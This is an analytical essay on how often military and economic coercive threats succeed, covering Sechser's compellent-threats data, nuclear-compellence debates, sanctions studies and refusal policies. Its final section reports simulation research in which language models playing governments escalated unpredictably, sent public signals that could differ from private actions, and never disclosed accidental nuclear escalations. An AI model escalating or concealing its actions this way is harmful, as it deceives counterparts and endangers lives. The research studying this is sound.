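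These diagnoses lead to different advice. A larger military effort might help if Iran doubted American staying power, but if Iran expected more attacks whatever it did, a larger effort could confirm that belief. Iran's demands included guarantees against future strikes, which gives some support to the second explanation. But Iran made those demands after the war had begun, so they are weak evidence of what its leaders believed in February. Iran's leaders may have been unwilling to give up enrichment on any terms.

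The February attack may also not have been a failed threat in the ordinary sense, because Trump may already have decided on war. If he had, no Iranian concession in Geneva could have prevented the attack. Sechser notes that some leaders make demands while planning to use force however the target replies, and that some scholars interpret the 2003 American ultimatum to Iraq this way. Trump said the day before the attack that he had not decided, and the public record does not show whether he had.

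An American promise would also have had to cover Israel. When Israel began its bombing campaign in June 2025, Trump at first opposed it and then joined in. The promise would therefore have meant little to Iran unless the United States could also restrain Israel.

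## How often threats between states succeed

The threats against Iran may have failed for several reasons, and one case cannot show whether threats usually fail. Historians remember threats that led to wars or famous crises, but are more likely to overlook those that worked quietly or that the target ignored. Estimating a success rate therefore requires a systematic list of threats and a rule for telling success from failure. Sechser compiled such a list, the Militarized Compellent Threats dataset, which runs from the armistice of November 1918 to 2001.

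### Counting threats and concessions

Sechser's dataset includes an episode if one state explicitly demands that another change the material status quo and threatens force if it refuses. The threat can be made in words or through public military manoeuvres that coincide with the demand. It need not come from a head of state. Attorney General Robert Kennedy delivered the most explicit American threat of the Cuban missile crisis to Ambassador Dobrynin, and Sechser includes it because Soviet leaders clearly believed the president had approved it.

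Sechser leaves out threats against rebels, terrorist groups and other non-state organisations. He also leaves out threats between states already at war, because the coercer no longer has to start one, and demands that a government only hinted at, because the target might have refused through misunderstanding. He keeps threats that look insincere in hindsight, because the target could not be sure they were insincere when it had to answer. These include probes by governments hoping for an easy victory and ultimatums that their makers wanted the target to reject.

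Each episode has a single target, so the Soviet threat against Britain and France during the Suez crisis of 1956 counts as two episodes. A long list of Japanese demands on China in 1936 counts as one, because Japan backed them all with one threat. Some episodes have several coercers, so the 210 episodes contain 242 pairs of coercer and target.

For each episode, Sechser records whether the target voluntarily complied with the main substance of the demands, with only some of them, or with none. He separately records what the coercer then took by force. The American-led coalition's threat against Iraq in 1990 counts as a failure because Iraq refused to leave Kuwait, even though the coalition later drove it out. The American demand in 1979 that Iran release the embassy hostages also counts as a failure, because the threat of force had faded by the time Iran freed them in 1981.

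### The record from 1918 to 2001

Targets complied in full in 87 of the 210 episodes, or 41.4 per cent. The rate varied with the coercer's characteristics and actions.

| | Episodes | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| **Coercer spent more on its military than the target** | 163 | 36.2% |
| **Coercer did not spend more** | 47 | 59.6% |
| **Coercer had nuclear weapons and the target did not** | 33 | 18.2% |
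| **No such nuclear advantage** | 177 | 45.8% |
| **Coercer made a show of force** | 162 | 50.0% |
| **No show of force** | 48 | 12.5% |
| **Democratic coercer** | 65 | 40.0% |
| **Other coercer** | 145 | 42.1% |

Each of these comparisons divides the episodes by one characteristic and ignores their other differences, so none shows that the characteristic caused the result. Strong states may succeed less often because they demand more, as in Sechser's bargaining model, or because targets do not trust their assurances. Some groups are also small. Only six threats succeeded when the coercer had a nuclear advantage, and if three of the 27 failures had been successes, the rate would have risen from 18 to 27 per cent.

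Like this table, *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) reports a low success rate for stronger coercers, and it puts the rate for strong states at about a third.

The largest gap in the table is between threats with and without a show of force. Mobilising troops may convince a target that the coercer is serious. Alternatively, the governments that mobilise may be the ones that were serious from the start, and their targets may have known it already. A bias in the opposite direction arises when a target gives in at once, because the coercer then has no reason to mobilise. This should raise the success rate of threats without a show of force, yet that rate was only one in eight, so it is hard to believe that military signals made no difference.

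The average also reflects the kinds of dispute that were common in the period. Japan appears as a coercer in 28 of the 242 pairs, more than any other state, largely because of its demands in the 1930s. The five years from 1935 to 1939 produced more threats than any other five-year period. Minor powers were the targets in 85 per cent of the pairs, and 123 of the 210 episodes involved territory. The average may therefore be a poor guide to demands over other issues, such as trade rules or weapons programmes.

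### Whether democracies make better threats

If audience costs make democracies' threats more credible, those threats should succeed more often. In Sechser's data, democracies succeeded two percentage points less often than other states, a difference that could easily be due to chance. He noted the contrast with shows of force, which raises doubts about Fearon's view that leaders do better to tie their hands than to sink costs.

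Several earlier statistical studies had found that democracies' threats succeed more often than those of other states. Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, re-examined the evidence and found it weak. The two most used datasets, one of international crises and one of militarised disputes, contain few successful democratic threats, and few threats of any kind. In the data on compellent threats, democracies did no better than other states.

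According to Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, only about 15 per cent of the entries in the crisis dataset and barely a tenth of those in the dispute dataset contain a coercive threat. Many of the disputes concern trespassing fishing boats or minor border clashes. The datasets also treat victory in war as a successful outcome, so the coalition's defeat of Iraq in 1991 counts as a success even though Iraq had rejected the coalition's ultimatum. A study based on these entries may show which states do well in conflicts without showing whether their threats work.

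### Nuclear weapons and compellence

Researchers disagree about nuclear weapons because of the same choice of data. *Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, uses the compellent threats data with a stricter test of success: the target must comply with all the demands, and the coercer must not have used force to get its way. In 1968 Czechoslovakia gave in to a Soviet demand to reverse its political reforms, but only after some fighting. Sechser originally counted this as a success, but the later chapter counts it as a failure.

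By the stricter test, nuclear-armed coercers succeeded 20 per cent of the time and other coercers 32 per cent. The success rate was 16 per cent when only the coercer had nuclear weapons, compared with 33 per cent for all other pairs. After controlling for conventional strength, earlier conflicts, the stakes and shows of force, Sechser and Fuhrmann estimated a 29 per cent chance of success for a nuclear-armed coercer and 41 per cent for a similar coercer without nuclear weapons, but this gap was not statistically significant. The analysis therefore provides no evidence that nuclear weapons help a coercer, though it does not establish that they reduce the chance of success.

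Sechser and Fuhrmann still found no nuclear advantage when they changed their methods. They counted warheads instead of only noting which states had them, and restricted the sample to threats made after 1945. They also tried looser tests of success, which allowed partial compliance or fighting in which the target suffered fewer than 100 deaths.

Sechser and Fuhrmann explain the result by the limits of nuclear weapons. Coercers often want territory or hostages, which a nuclear attack could not seize and might destroy. An attack would also bring severe diplomatic and economic consequences, and a coercer's survival is seldom at stake, since it has been living without what it demands. In principle a coercer could rely on brinkmanship instead, but they found that leaders rarely want to give up that much control. Nuclear-armed coercers made a show of force 78 per cent of the time, hardly more often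 than other coercers, who did so 74 per cent of the time.

Sechser and Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear powers do badly because they make harder demands. They compared how often each group demanded territory or a change of leadership, which they treated as high stakes. Nuclear powers did so less often, in 51 per cent of cases compared with 72 per cent for other states. American threats also failed to free the crew of the USS *Pueblo* in 1968, though North Korea would have lost little materially by releasing them. But the measure of stakes is crude. The American demand in 1964 that North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgents in the South would count as low-stakes because it concerned a policy, although Hanoi regarded the struggle as vital.

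The ten successes by nuclear-armed coercers came from only seven crises. In *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of the book, Perkovich (2017) points out that the withdrawal of Serb heavy artillery from around Sarajevo in 1994 counts three times, because the United States, Britain and France all made the threat. Among the failures, the same three governments' demand in 1993 that the Bosnian Serbs accept a peace plan also counts three times.

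Sechser and Fuhrmann also analysed 348 territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995, including those without an explicit threat. According to Perkovich, states with nuclear weapons won concessions at a rate of 35 per cent and states without them at 36 per cent. This comparison is useful support because it does not depend on the rules for identifying threats.

### The case for nuclear superiority

Kroenig reached a very different conclusion from Sechser and Fuhrmann in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, divided into 52 pairs of opponents, and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. This fits his theory that superior states can run greater risks. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter from his later book, reports that superior states were over ten times more likely than inferior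 ones to achieve their basic goals.

In a blog debate about the two articles, Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that the superior side had won only 10 of the 20 crises, which they compared to a coin flip. But on their own list, the inferior side won only two, over the Berlin Wall in 1961 and Angola in 1975, and eight had no winner, so the superior side won five times as often as its opponent. Sechser and Fuhrmann were measuring how often the superior side won, whereas Kroenig asked which side does better.

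Their stronger objection is that many of the victories have nothing to do with compellence. In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, the United States sent warships after China held threatening military exercises, and China did not attack Taiwan. If American power contributed to that outcome, it did so by deterrence. In 1964, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to the Congo to rescue hostages, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The crisis data count this as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although the United States had demanded nothing from it.

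In the same debate, Kroenig (2013) criticized the compellent threats data. A show of force was almost the only thing that predicted success in Sechser and Fuhrmann's main analysis, and some of their additional tests implied that weak states coerce more effectively than strong ones. Kroenig found this so implausible that he advised scholars not to use the data. But an unexpected result doesn't prove that the data were coded badly, and strong states tend to demand more, which could explain it. Kroenig's case would be stronger if he could identify episodes that Sechser had misclassified and show that correcting them changed the result.

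Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reanalysed his data in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that a state's ability to keep its weapons safe from attack mattered more than having a larger arsenal. They also warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few crises, because the results depended on the choice of statistical model. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that advocates of superiority use historical evidence selectively and that the primary record often contradicts them.

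### Actual nuclear threats

Most threats by nuclear-armed states do not mention nuclear weapons. The introduction to *Roundtable XI-15*, an H-Diplo/ISSF debate about Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, summarises Reiter's comparison of such a state to a traffic officer who happens to carry a gun. Drivers follow her directions, but the gun probably has little effect on whether they do. Reiter noted that the book identifies only 19 overt nuclear threats, and that two of them seemed to influence events.

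Downes and Glaser, in *Compelling with the Bomb*, a draft from January 2024, looked only for cases in which a state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened, openly or by its actions, to use a nuclear weapon. They found such a threat in just six of the 50 pairs with a nuclear-armed coercer in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, and in 17 per cent of Kroenig's pairs. Their own search produced ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945, in nine cases. Three succeeded, a rate of 30 per cent:

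- After bombing Hiroshima in August 1945, the United States warned Japan that more atomic bombs would follow unless it surrendered.
- In October 1962 the United States raised its nuclear alert level while demanding that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba.
- In August 1969 Soviet officials asked other governments how they would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear facilities, while Moscow was pressing China to return to border talks. An earlier threat, in which Soviet bombers practised attacks on models of those facilities, had failed.

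With only ten threats, the success rate depends heavily on which cases are counted. Two of the failures, Nixon's alert of 1969 and a veiled American message to Egypt in 1973, barely qualify as nuclear threats. Without them the rate would be three in eight, or 38 per cent. Excluding wartime threats, as Sechser does, would remove the warning to Japan and leave two successes in nine, or 22 per cent. Downes and Glaser also accept that their three successes may have had other causes besides the nuclear threat. The success rate is therefore better evidence that nuclear compellence sometimes works than of how often it will.

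The same crisis can count as a success in one study and a failure in another. The second column below uses the crisis data behind Kroenig's study.

| Crisis | Crisis data: who won? | Sechser and Fuhrmann: did the threat work? | Downes and Glaser: did the nuclear threat work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Suez, 1956** | The United States and the Soviet Union | Yes, against Britain and France | No, because they very likely withdrew for other reasons |
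| **Berlin, 1961** | The Soviet Union | Not included | No |
| **Cuba, 1962** | The United States | Yes | Yes |
| **Soviet–Chinese border, 1969** | Nobody, or the Soviet Union in Kroenig's version | No, because China agreed to talks only after fighting | The first did not, the second did |
| **India and Pakistan, 2001–02** | India | No | No |

Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Kroenig asks whether the side with more warheads tends to do better in a crisis, for whatever reason. Sechser and Fuhrmann ask whether states with nuclear weapons get more concessions when they make threats. Downes and Glaser ask whether targets give in when the threat itself is nuclear. A larger arsenal could help a state protect what it has without helping it take anything, in which case the findings of Kroenig and of Sechser and Fuhrmann could both be right.

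Sechser and Fuhrmann's answer is the most useful for judging ordinary compellent threats, because they compare nuclear-armed coercers with others and exclude crises without a demand. It is less useful for judging the rare case in which a government cares enough to threaten nuclear war. Downes and Glaser argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026) that the nuclear balance should affect the outcome mainly when the threat surprises the target, because a target that expected the threat would already have considered the balance when deciding to enter the crisis.

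### The American record

American leaders have often tried coercive diplomacy, which the U.S. Institute of Peace's *The United States and Coercive Diplomacy* defines as the threat or limited use of force to change the behaviour of a state or group. The page introduces a 2003 book, edited by Robert Art and Patrick Cronin, that examines eight American attempts since the end of the Cold War. The institute's definition allows for a few air strikes, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann's strict test counts a threat as a failure once the coercer needs force. The definition also covers groups such as terrorist organisations, which Sechser leaves out.

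Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain's *Cheap Threats* (2016) attributes American failures to professional soldiers, precision weapons, drones and borrowed money, which let the United States use force with less sacrifice. A threat that takes little sacrifice to make or carry out is weak evidence of how much Washington cares, so targets expect the United States to give up if the first strikes do not work. In support, she reports that American compellent threats succeeded in 55 per cent of 11 cases during the Cold War and in 25 per cent of eight cases afterwards.

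In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser questions three of the Cold War successes. The first is the supposed nuclear ultimatum to China in 1953. Even if it reached Beijing, it won nothing that China had not already conceded. The second is the American naval deployment during Syria's invasion of Jordan in 1970. It was meant to deter Soviet interference, and Syria's tanks stopped because of mechanical breakdowns and fierce Jordanian resistance. The third is the bombing of North Vietnam in December 1972. Hanoi then signed a peace agreement, but it had accepted almost the same terms three months earlier, and the United States had already carried out its threat.

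If all three count as failures, the Cold War success rate falls from six in eleven to three in eleven, or 27 per cent, and the difference between the periods almost disappears. Sechser considers the three cases ambiguous, so his lower figure is no more certain than hers. The difference was not statistically significant even with the original coding.

Sechser also doubts the idea that targets cannot tell how determined Washington is when using force requires little sacrifice. If force required so little of the United States, a target would have little reason to think it would stop. In Libya in 2011, President Obama announced that he would not send ground troops, and Qaddafi could see that Washington was unwilling to make the sacrifices of a long war. In Sechser's reading, the United States had made the limits of its commitment too clear. This explanation fits Pfundstein Chamberlain's case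 studies better.

### Comparing deterrent threats

Deterrent threats appear to succeed somewhat more often than compellent ones. Sechser cites Paul Huth's 1988 study, which found that threats to protect another state succeeded about 59 per cent of the time, and Vesna Danilovic's 2002 study, which put the rate among great powers at 50 per cent. His own figure for compellent threats is 41.4 per cent.

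The comparison gives only weak support to the common belief that compellence is harder than deterrence. The studies cover different kinds of crisis, and the threats in them may have involved different stakes. The deterrence successes may also include cases in which the other state never meant to attack, whereas a coercer has little reason to demand something the target was about to give up anyway. On the other hand, the studies by Huth and Danilovic cover threats made when an attack already seemed possible. They leave out the many occasions when nobody considered attacking because the likely response was obvious, and these might be deterrence's greatest successes.

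An earlier study by Walter Petersen (1986) collected both deterrent and compellent threats and also found that deterrence succeeded more often. But Petersen treated every war between states as a failed compellent threat. Egypt and Syria appear in his data as unsuccessful coercers in 1973, though they attacked Israel by surprise without first making a demand. Counting such wars makes compellence look less effective than it is.

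### Economic sanctions

Researchers have had a similar argument about economic pressure. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott surveyed sanctions up to 1990 and reported that 34 per cent succeeded, but only 24 per cent of those imposed after 1973. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender achieved its aim and one for how much the sanctions contributed, and counted the case as a success if the product was 9 or more. A case could therefore count as a success even if the sender did not get everything it wanted and other pressures contributed to the result.

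Robert Pape's *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) examined the 40 cases, out of 115, that an earlier study had counted as successes. Pape accepted only five, a success rate of about 4 per cent. He attributed 18 of the others to the use of force and found no evidence in eight that the target had made the concession. Six were not economic sanctions by his definition, and three were unclear.

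Pape's test is suited to judging whether sanctions can replace war. It is too severe for a government that wants to know whether adding sanctions to other measures will help, because it doesn't count a concession as a success for sanctions if force also helped to produce it. Hufbauer and his colleagues' test has the opposite weakness, since it relies on a judgement about how much the sanctions contributed.

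Both figures leave out most cases in which a government threatened sanctions and the target gave way before they began. The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset, which Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi updated in 2014, contains 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005, including threats that never led to sanctions. Research on such threats suggests that economic coercion succeeds more often than the older figures imply, because a target willing to yield has good reason to do so before it suffers any losses.

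### The rates side by side

| Study | Cases | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sechser** | 210 military compellent threats, 1918–2001 | Full compliance | 41% |
| **Sechser and Fuhrmann** | The same threats, counted by pair | Full compliance without force | 20% for nuclear-armed coercers, 32% for others |
| **Kroenig**, as counted by Sechser and Fuhrmann | 20 crises between nuclear-armed states | The side with the larger arsenal wins the crisis | 50% |
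| **Downes and Glaser** | 10 nuclear compellent threats since 1945 | The target complies, plausibly because of the threat | 30% |
| **Pfundstein Chamberlain** | 19 American compellent threats | The target concedes before the United States carries out the threat | 55% in the Cold War, 25% afterwards |
| **Huth** | Threats to protect another state | Deterrence holds | 59% |
| **Danilovic** | The same kind of threat among great powers | Deterrence holds | 50% |
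| **Hufbauer and colleagues** | Economic sanctions up to 1990 | At least partial success, with a contribution from sanctions | 34% |
| **Pape** | The same sanctions | A concession due to sanctions and not to force | About 4% |

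## What the failure rate says about refusing

In 123 of the 210 episodes in Sechser's data, the target did not fully comply. This failure rate does not by itself show that a government should refuse a threat. The data contain only disputes in which a coercer made a threat, and they count a threat as a failure even if the coercer then took what it wanted by force. Coercers may keep making threats even when most of them fail.

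### Disputes without a threat

A coercer does not need to threaten a target that will give in anyway, and gains little by threatening one that is certain to refuse. Recorded threats should therefore come mostly from disputes whose outcome was in doubt. Sechser compares coercive bargaining to a civil lawsuit, in which both sides have reason to settle before they pay for a trial. Few cases go to trial, so their verdicts would be a poor guide to how often people with a legal claim get paid.

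Suppose that there are 100 disputes in which one state wants something from another. The table gives two invented versions of what might happen.

| | Many quiet concessions | Many known refusers |
|---|---|---|
| **Target gives way before any threat** | 40 | 5 |
| **Coercer makes a threat and target concedes** | 16 | 16 |
| **Coercer makes a threat and target refuses** | 24 | 24 |
| **Coercer makes no threat because it expects a refusal** | 20 | 55 |
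| **Success rate of recorded threats** | 40% | 40% |
| **Disputes in which the coercer gets its way** | 56% | 21% |

A historian with a perfect list of threats would find the same success rate in both versions. That rate understates how often the coercer gets its way in the first version and overstates it in the second.

The success rate can also move in the wrong direction. In the first version, suppose that ten of the 16 targets that conceded under threat become so afraid of the coercer that they give way before being threatened. The success rate falls to six in 30, or 20 per cent, although the coercer gets as much as before with less effort. Or suppose that ten of the 24 targets that refused make it known in advance that they will refuse, and coercers leave them alone. Because refusing has become more effective, the success rate rises to 16 in 30, or 53 per cent, and threats look more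 effective than before.

Some benefits of a reputation for refusing may appear in the data as successes for the coercer. If a coercer expects stiff resistance and asks for something worth 2 instead of 6, a target that agrees has complied in full, but its reputation has saved it 4. *Goliath's Curse* adds that a coercer can offer a side payment to compensate the target for the damage to its reputation from conceding. The Soviet withdrawal from Cuba counts as full compliance, although Khrushchev obtained two American promises in return.

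Quiet concessions may be less common in compellence than in deterrence. Sechser points out that a threat such as "do not invade" can work unstated, whereas a demand for a specific action is harder to imply. This is a reason to doubt the 40 quiet concessions in the first version, but it doesn't show how many targets escape threats because coercers expect them to refuse.

In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for selection with a statistical model that jointly estimates how likely a state is to make a threat and how likely the threat is to succeed. Nuclear-armed states still had no clear advantage. The correction makes their comparison between nuclear-armed and other coercers more reliable, but they did not ask whether targets known for refusing receive fewer threats.

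### Why a credible refusal may fail

Coercers choose targets partly by how they expect the targets to respond. In *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, Fearon (2002) used this idea to explain how two research teams reached opposite conclusions from the same set of crises. In each crisis, a challenger had threatened a state and a defender had threatened to resist. Huth and Russett found that the defender's threat succeeded in 34 of 58 cases. Lebow and Stein accepted only ten of those cases, because they wanted evidence that the challenger had seriously intended to attack and the defender to fight, and they found at most two successes.

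Fearon's explanation is that challengers consider how likely the defender is to resist before they make a threat. If making a threat and then backing down hurts leaders politically, an opportunist, who wants an easy gain but would not fight for it, will avoid a defender that seems likely to resist. The challengers that remain are mostly willing to fight. They believe the defender when it announces that it will resist, but they had already allowed for resistance when they decided to make the challenge. A defender that seemed likely to give way attracts more opportunists, and even a doubtful show of resistance may be enough to make them back down. Lebow and Stein kept only the crises in which both sides appeared serious, which were the ones in which the defender's threat was least likely to work.

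In Fearon's argument, making a threat more credible would still improve its chance of success in any one crisis. The link between credibility and failure appears only when researchers compare crises that began with different expectations. His earlier article, *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994), had already used a model of crisis signalling to revise the common view that a threat works better when power or interests favour its maker. An alliance, for example, may discourage most challenges to the ally, yet deterrence may fail more often in the crises that still occur.

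He illustrates the argument with July 1914. Austrian leaders expected Serbia to reject their ultimatum, so when Serbia mobilised they had no reason to change their plans. Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, apparently thought Russia about as likely to fight as to stay out. Reports of Russian military preparations soon convinced him that it would fight, but he responded by trying to make Russia look responsible for the war. He had thought British intervention less likely. When a clearer British warning reached Berlin on 29 July, he twice urged restraint on Vienna, even though German leaders still doubted that Britain would fight, and did so until it declared war on 4 August. Britain's threat was the least believable of the three and had the most effect on German policy, but it came too late.

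In Fearon's other main example, Germany sent gunboats in 1902–03 to make Venezuela pay its debts, after inquiries in Washington suggested that the United States would not resist. President Theodore Roosevelt then concentrated a large fleet in the Caribbean and issued veiled warnings. Germany accepted arbitration, although it is doubtful that Roosevelt would have gone to war.

These cases fit the theory, but they are only a few of the cases in the data, and the evidence about what leaders expected is imperfect. The evidence for Bethmann Hollweg's views on Russia, for example, comes largely from his assistant's diary, which Fearon uses with some caution.

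The defender in these crises is in much the same position as a target that refuses a demand. Suppose 100 coercers are considering a threat against the same target. Eighty are opportunists who would back down after a refusal, and 20 would carry out the threat. If they know nothing about the target, all 100 make the threat, and 20 per cent of refusals lead to punishment. Now suppose the target becomes known for refusing, and 70 of the opportunists make no threat because they don't want to have to back down. Only 30 coercers make the threat, but 20 of them carry it out, so 67 per cent of refusals lead to punishment. The target's reputation has prevented 70 threats without adding any punishments, but a researcher who looked only at recorded threats might conclude that it had made refusing more dangerous.

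### What happens after a refusal

A target refuses successfully if the coercer drops the demand and leaves it alone. The threats Sechser counts as failures also had many other outcomes. Some targets complied in part, and others were attacked or lost what they had refused to give up. Sechser notes that failed threats often precede successful military operations.

The dataset separately records whether the coercer used violence at any time during the episode and whether the target suffered at least 100 deaths. A third variable, "compulsion", records whether a coercer that used force ended up with all, some or none of what it had demanded. Sechser's article introducing the data defines these variables but reports no totals for them, so it does not show how often a refusal led to an attack, or how often the coercer then took what it wanted.

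The coercers' successes probably include some refusals that ended badly for the target. Targets complied in full in 41.4 per cent of episodes, but only a little over 30 per cent of threats succeeded under the stricter test in *Standoffs*, which excludes cases where the coercer needed force. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is based on episodes and the second on pairs of states. Still, the gap suggests that about a quarter of the targets that complied did so only after the coercer had used force, and many of these had presumably refused at first.

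*Standoffs* also lists about 40 failed threats by nuclear-armed states. The list gives only the demands, but in many cases what happened next is well known. In at least 17 cases the coercer attacked the target, as the United States did in Panama in 1989 and Britain did in the Falkland Islands in 1982. Some of the 17 cases come from the same war, because more than one state had made the threat. The list is also a poor sample of threats in general, since nuclear-armed states are usually strong enough to attack. But it shows that a target cannot treat the failure rate of threats as its chance of escaping harm.

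The table adds Finland's refusal in 1939 to four cases from the list.

| Target and demand | Did the coercer attack? | Did the coercer get what it wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| **North Korea, 1968:** release the USS *Pueblo* | No | It got the crew back after eleven months and a signed apology, but not the ship |
| **Egypt, 1956:** open the Suez Canal | Yes | No, Britain withdrew and Egypt kept control of the canal |
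| **Vietnam, 1979:** leave Cambodia | Yes | No, Vietnamese troops stayed for another ten years |
| **Iraq, 1990:** leave Kuwait | Yes | Yes, by force |
| **Finland, 1939:** give up territory and bases | Yes | Yes, and it took more territory than it had first demanded |

Only North Korea escaped attack. Egypt and Vietnam kept what they had refused to give up, but had to fight for it. Iraq and Finland fought and still lost what the coercer had demanded, though Finland kept its independence, unlike the Baltic states.

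A target will tolerate less risk of punishment if the coercer would also seize the thing in dispute. In the threat game, a target that refuses and is punished loses 10 but keeps the thing demanded, which is worth 4. If the coercer would also seize it, the target would lose 14, and its critical risk would fall from 40 per cent to 4/14, or about 29 per cent.

### How often a threat has to succeed

Even if refusing did targets no harm, a failure rate of almost 60 per cent would not necessarily discourage coercers. In the threat game, a coercer gains 4 from a concession and loses 2 by punishing a refusal. If it always carries out its threats and *s* is the share that succeed, its average payoff is

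4*s* − 2(1 − *s*) = 6*s* − 2.

The coercer breaks even when *s* is one third. At 41.4 per cent, the rate in Sechser's data, it would gain about 0.48 per threat. If a quarter of the concessions came only after the coercer had lost 2 by punishing, the gain would fall to about 0.28, which is still better than making no threat.

A coercer that can bluff without penalty gains 4 from a concession and loses nothing from a refusal, so any success rate above zero makes bluffing worthwhile. More generally, the break-even rate depends on how much the coercer loses from a refusal.

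| Coercer's loss after a refusal | Success rate needed to break even | Average payoff at a success rate of 41.4% |
|---|---|---|
| **0 (a free bluff)** | Anything above 0% | +1.66 |
| **1 (a bluff with a small penalty)** | 20% | +1.07 |
| **2 (punishment in the threat game)** | 33% | +0.48 |
| **4 (a more costly punishment)** | 50% | −0.69 |

The payoffs are invented, so the table does not show that real threats were worth making. Governments do not choose threats at random from the historical record, so a coercer would compare the break-even rate with its chance of success against a particular target.

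This choice affects the overall success rate. Imagine ten targets whose chances of conceding are 5 per cent, 15 per cent and so on up to 95 per cent, and suppose the coercer knows each chance. A coercer that always punishes refusals will threaten only the seven targets whose chances are above a third, and will succeed 65 per cent of the time on average. A coercer that can bluff freely will threaten all ten and succeed 50 per cent of the time. The targets are equally willing to refuse in both cases. A low success rate may therefore mean that coercers lose little when a threat fails, rather than that targets are good at resisting.

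Threats can become unprofitable if enough targets refuse. Historically, 41.4 per cent of targets have conceded. If about one in five of those had refused instead, the rate would fall to a third, and a coercer that always punishes refusal would no longer gain on average. A coercer that could tell in advance which targets would refuse would leave them alone and continue to threaten the others. Otherwise, the targets that refused would be punished, while everyone would benefit from fewer threats.

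Refusals would not discourage every coercer. One that loses nothing when a bluff fails would keep making threats as long as any target might concede. A coercer that could seize the prize by force would gain even if the target refused. If fighting won it the full prize of 4 but caused losses of 2, it would gain 2 from a refusal and 4 from a concession, so its threat would really be a warning. A policy of refusing would not remove its reason to make the demand.

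### What a study of refusal would need

To find out whether a refusal policy works, researchers would have to start with disputes rather than threats. The territorial disputes that Sechser and Fuhrmann analysed from Paul Huth and Todd Allee's data set are a useful model because they include disputes without an explicit threat. But a study of refusal would also need to record whether the target had committed itself to refuse before any threat, and whether the potential coercer knew about that commitment and believed it.

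The most important evidence would concern threats that governments considered and then dropped. Archives and memoirs sometimes reveal these decisions and the reasons for them. Fearon recommends that scholars trace the choices that "make cases of nothing into cases of something". This would be slow, and governments are likely to leave better records of threats they debated than of those they never thought worth discussing.

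A state can also lose territory without first being threatened. According to Dartmouth College's Dickey Center, the political scientist Dan Altman has catalogued 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. Before 1945, states often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war over it. A policy of refusing demands might encourage such seizures, because a coercer that expects a demand to fail can act without making one. Researchers would need to count these seizures as well as threats, or they might credit the policy with preventing losses that still happened by other means.

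They would also have to follow each target after its refusal, recording any attack, what the target lost and whether the coercer or anyone else made further demands. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's finding that states which back down face more challenges later is some evidence that firmness has lasting benefits. But those benefits depend on how other states interpret the firmness. Myrick and Wang (2026) argue in *Today Ukraine, Tomorrow Taiwan?* that the claim that resolve in one crisis deters challengers in another assumes that a new challenger revises its opinion of the defender after the first crisis and uses it to predict how the defender would behave in a different one.

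Comparing states with and without refusal policies would raise a further problem. A government is more likely to adopt such a policy if it is strong, has capable allies or cares deeply about what others might demand, and any of these could discourage threats without the policy. The best evidence would come from targets that adopted or abandoned a policy for reasons unrelated to the threats they expected, but such cases are probably rare.

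The threat game shows which quantities matter most. Suppose that a target would otherwise concede to every threat and lose 4 each time. A refusal policy reduces the number of threats to a fraction *m* of what it would have been, and coercers punish a fraction *f* of the refusals that follow. For each threat that the target would have faced without the policy, it now loses 10*mf* on average, so the policy is better than always conceding if

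*mf* < 0.4.

If the policy prevents half of the threats and coercers punish 70 per cent of the remaining refusals, *mf* is 0.35 and the policy is worthwhile. If it prevents only 30 per cent of threats, *mf* is 0.49 and it is not. The compellent threats data could help researchers estimate *f* for ordinary targets. But by Fearon's argument, *f* could be higher for targets known to refuse, because the coercers that still threaten them are more determined. Researchers cannot estimate *m* from the data, which do not include threats that were never made.

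## How language models handle threats in simulated crises

In several recent simulated crises, large language models have played the part of governments. Simulations let researchers record every threat, the reasoning written before it and the options each side passed over, which historians of real crises can rarely do. In an early experiment, summarised in Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict.

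Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) looked more closely at threats between models, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three companies have since released newer models. Each pair of models played six games, in different scenarios, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The models led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender, through protests and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference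 between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game.

Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action up to three steps higher. Only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent about an accident, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

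### How opponents responded

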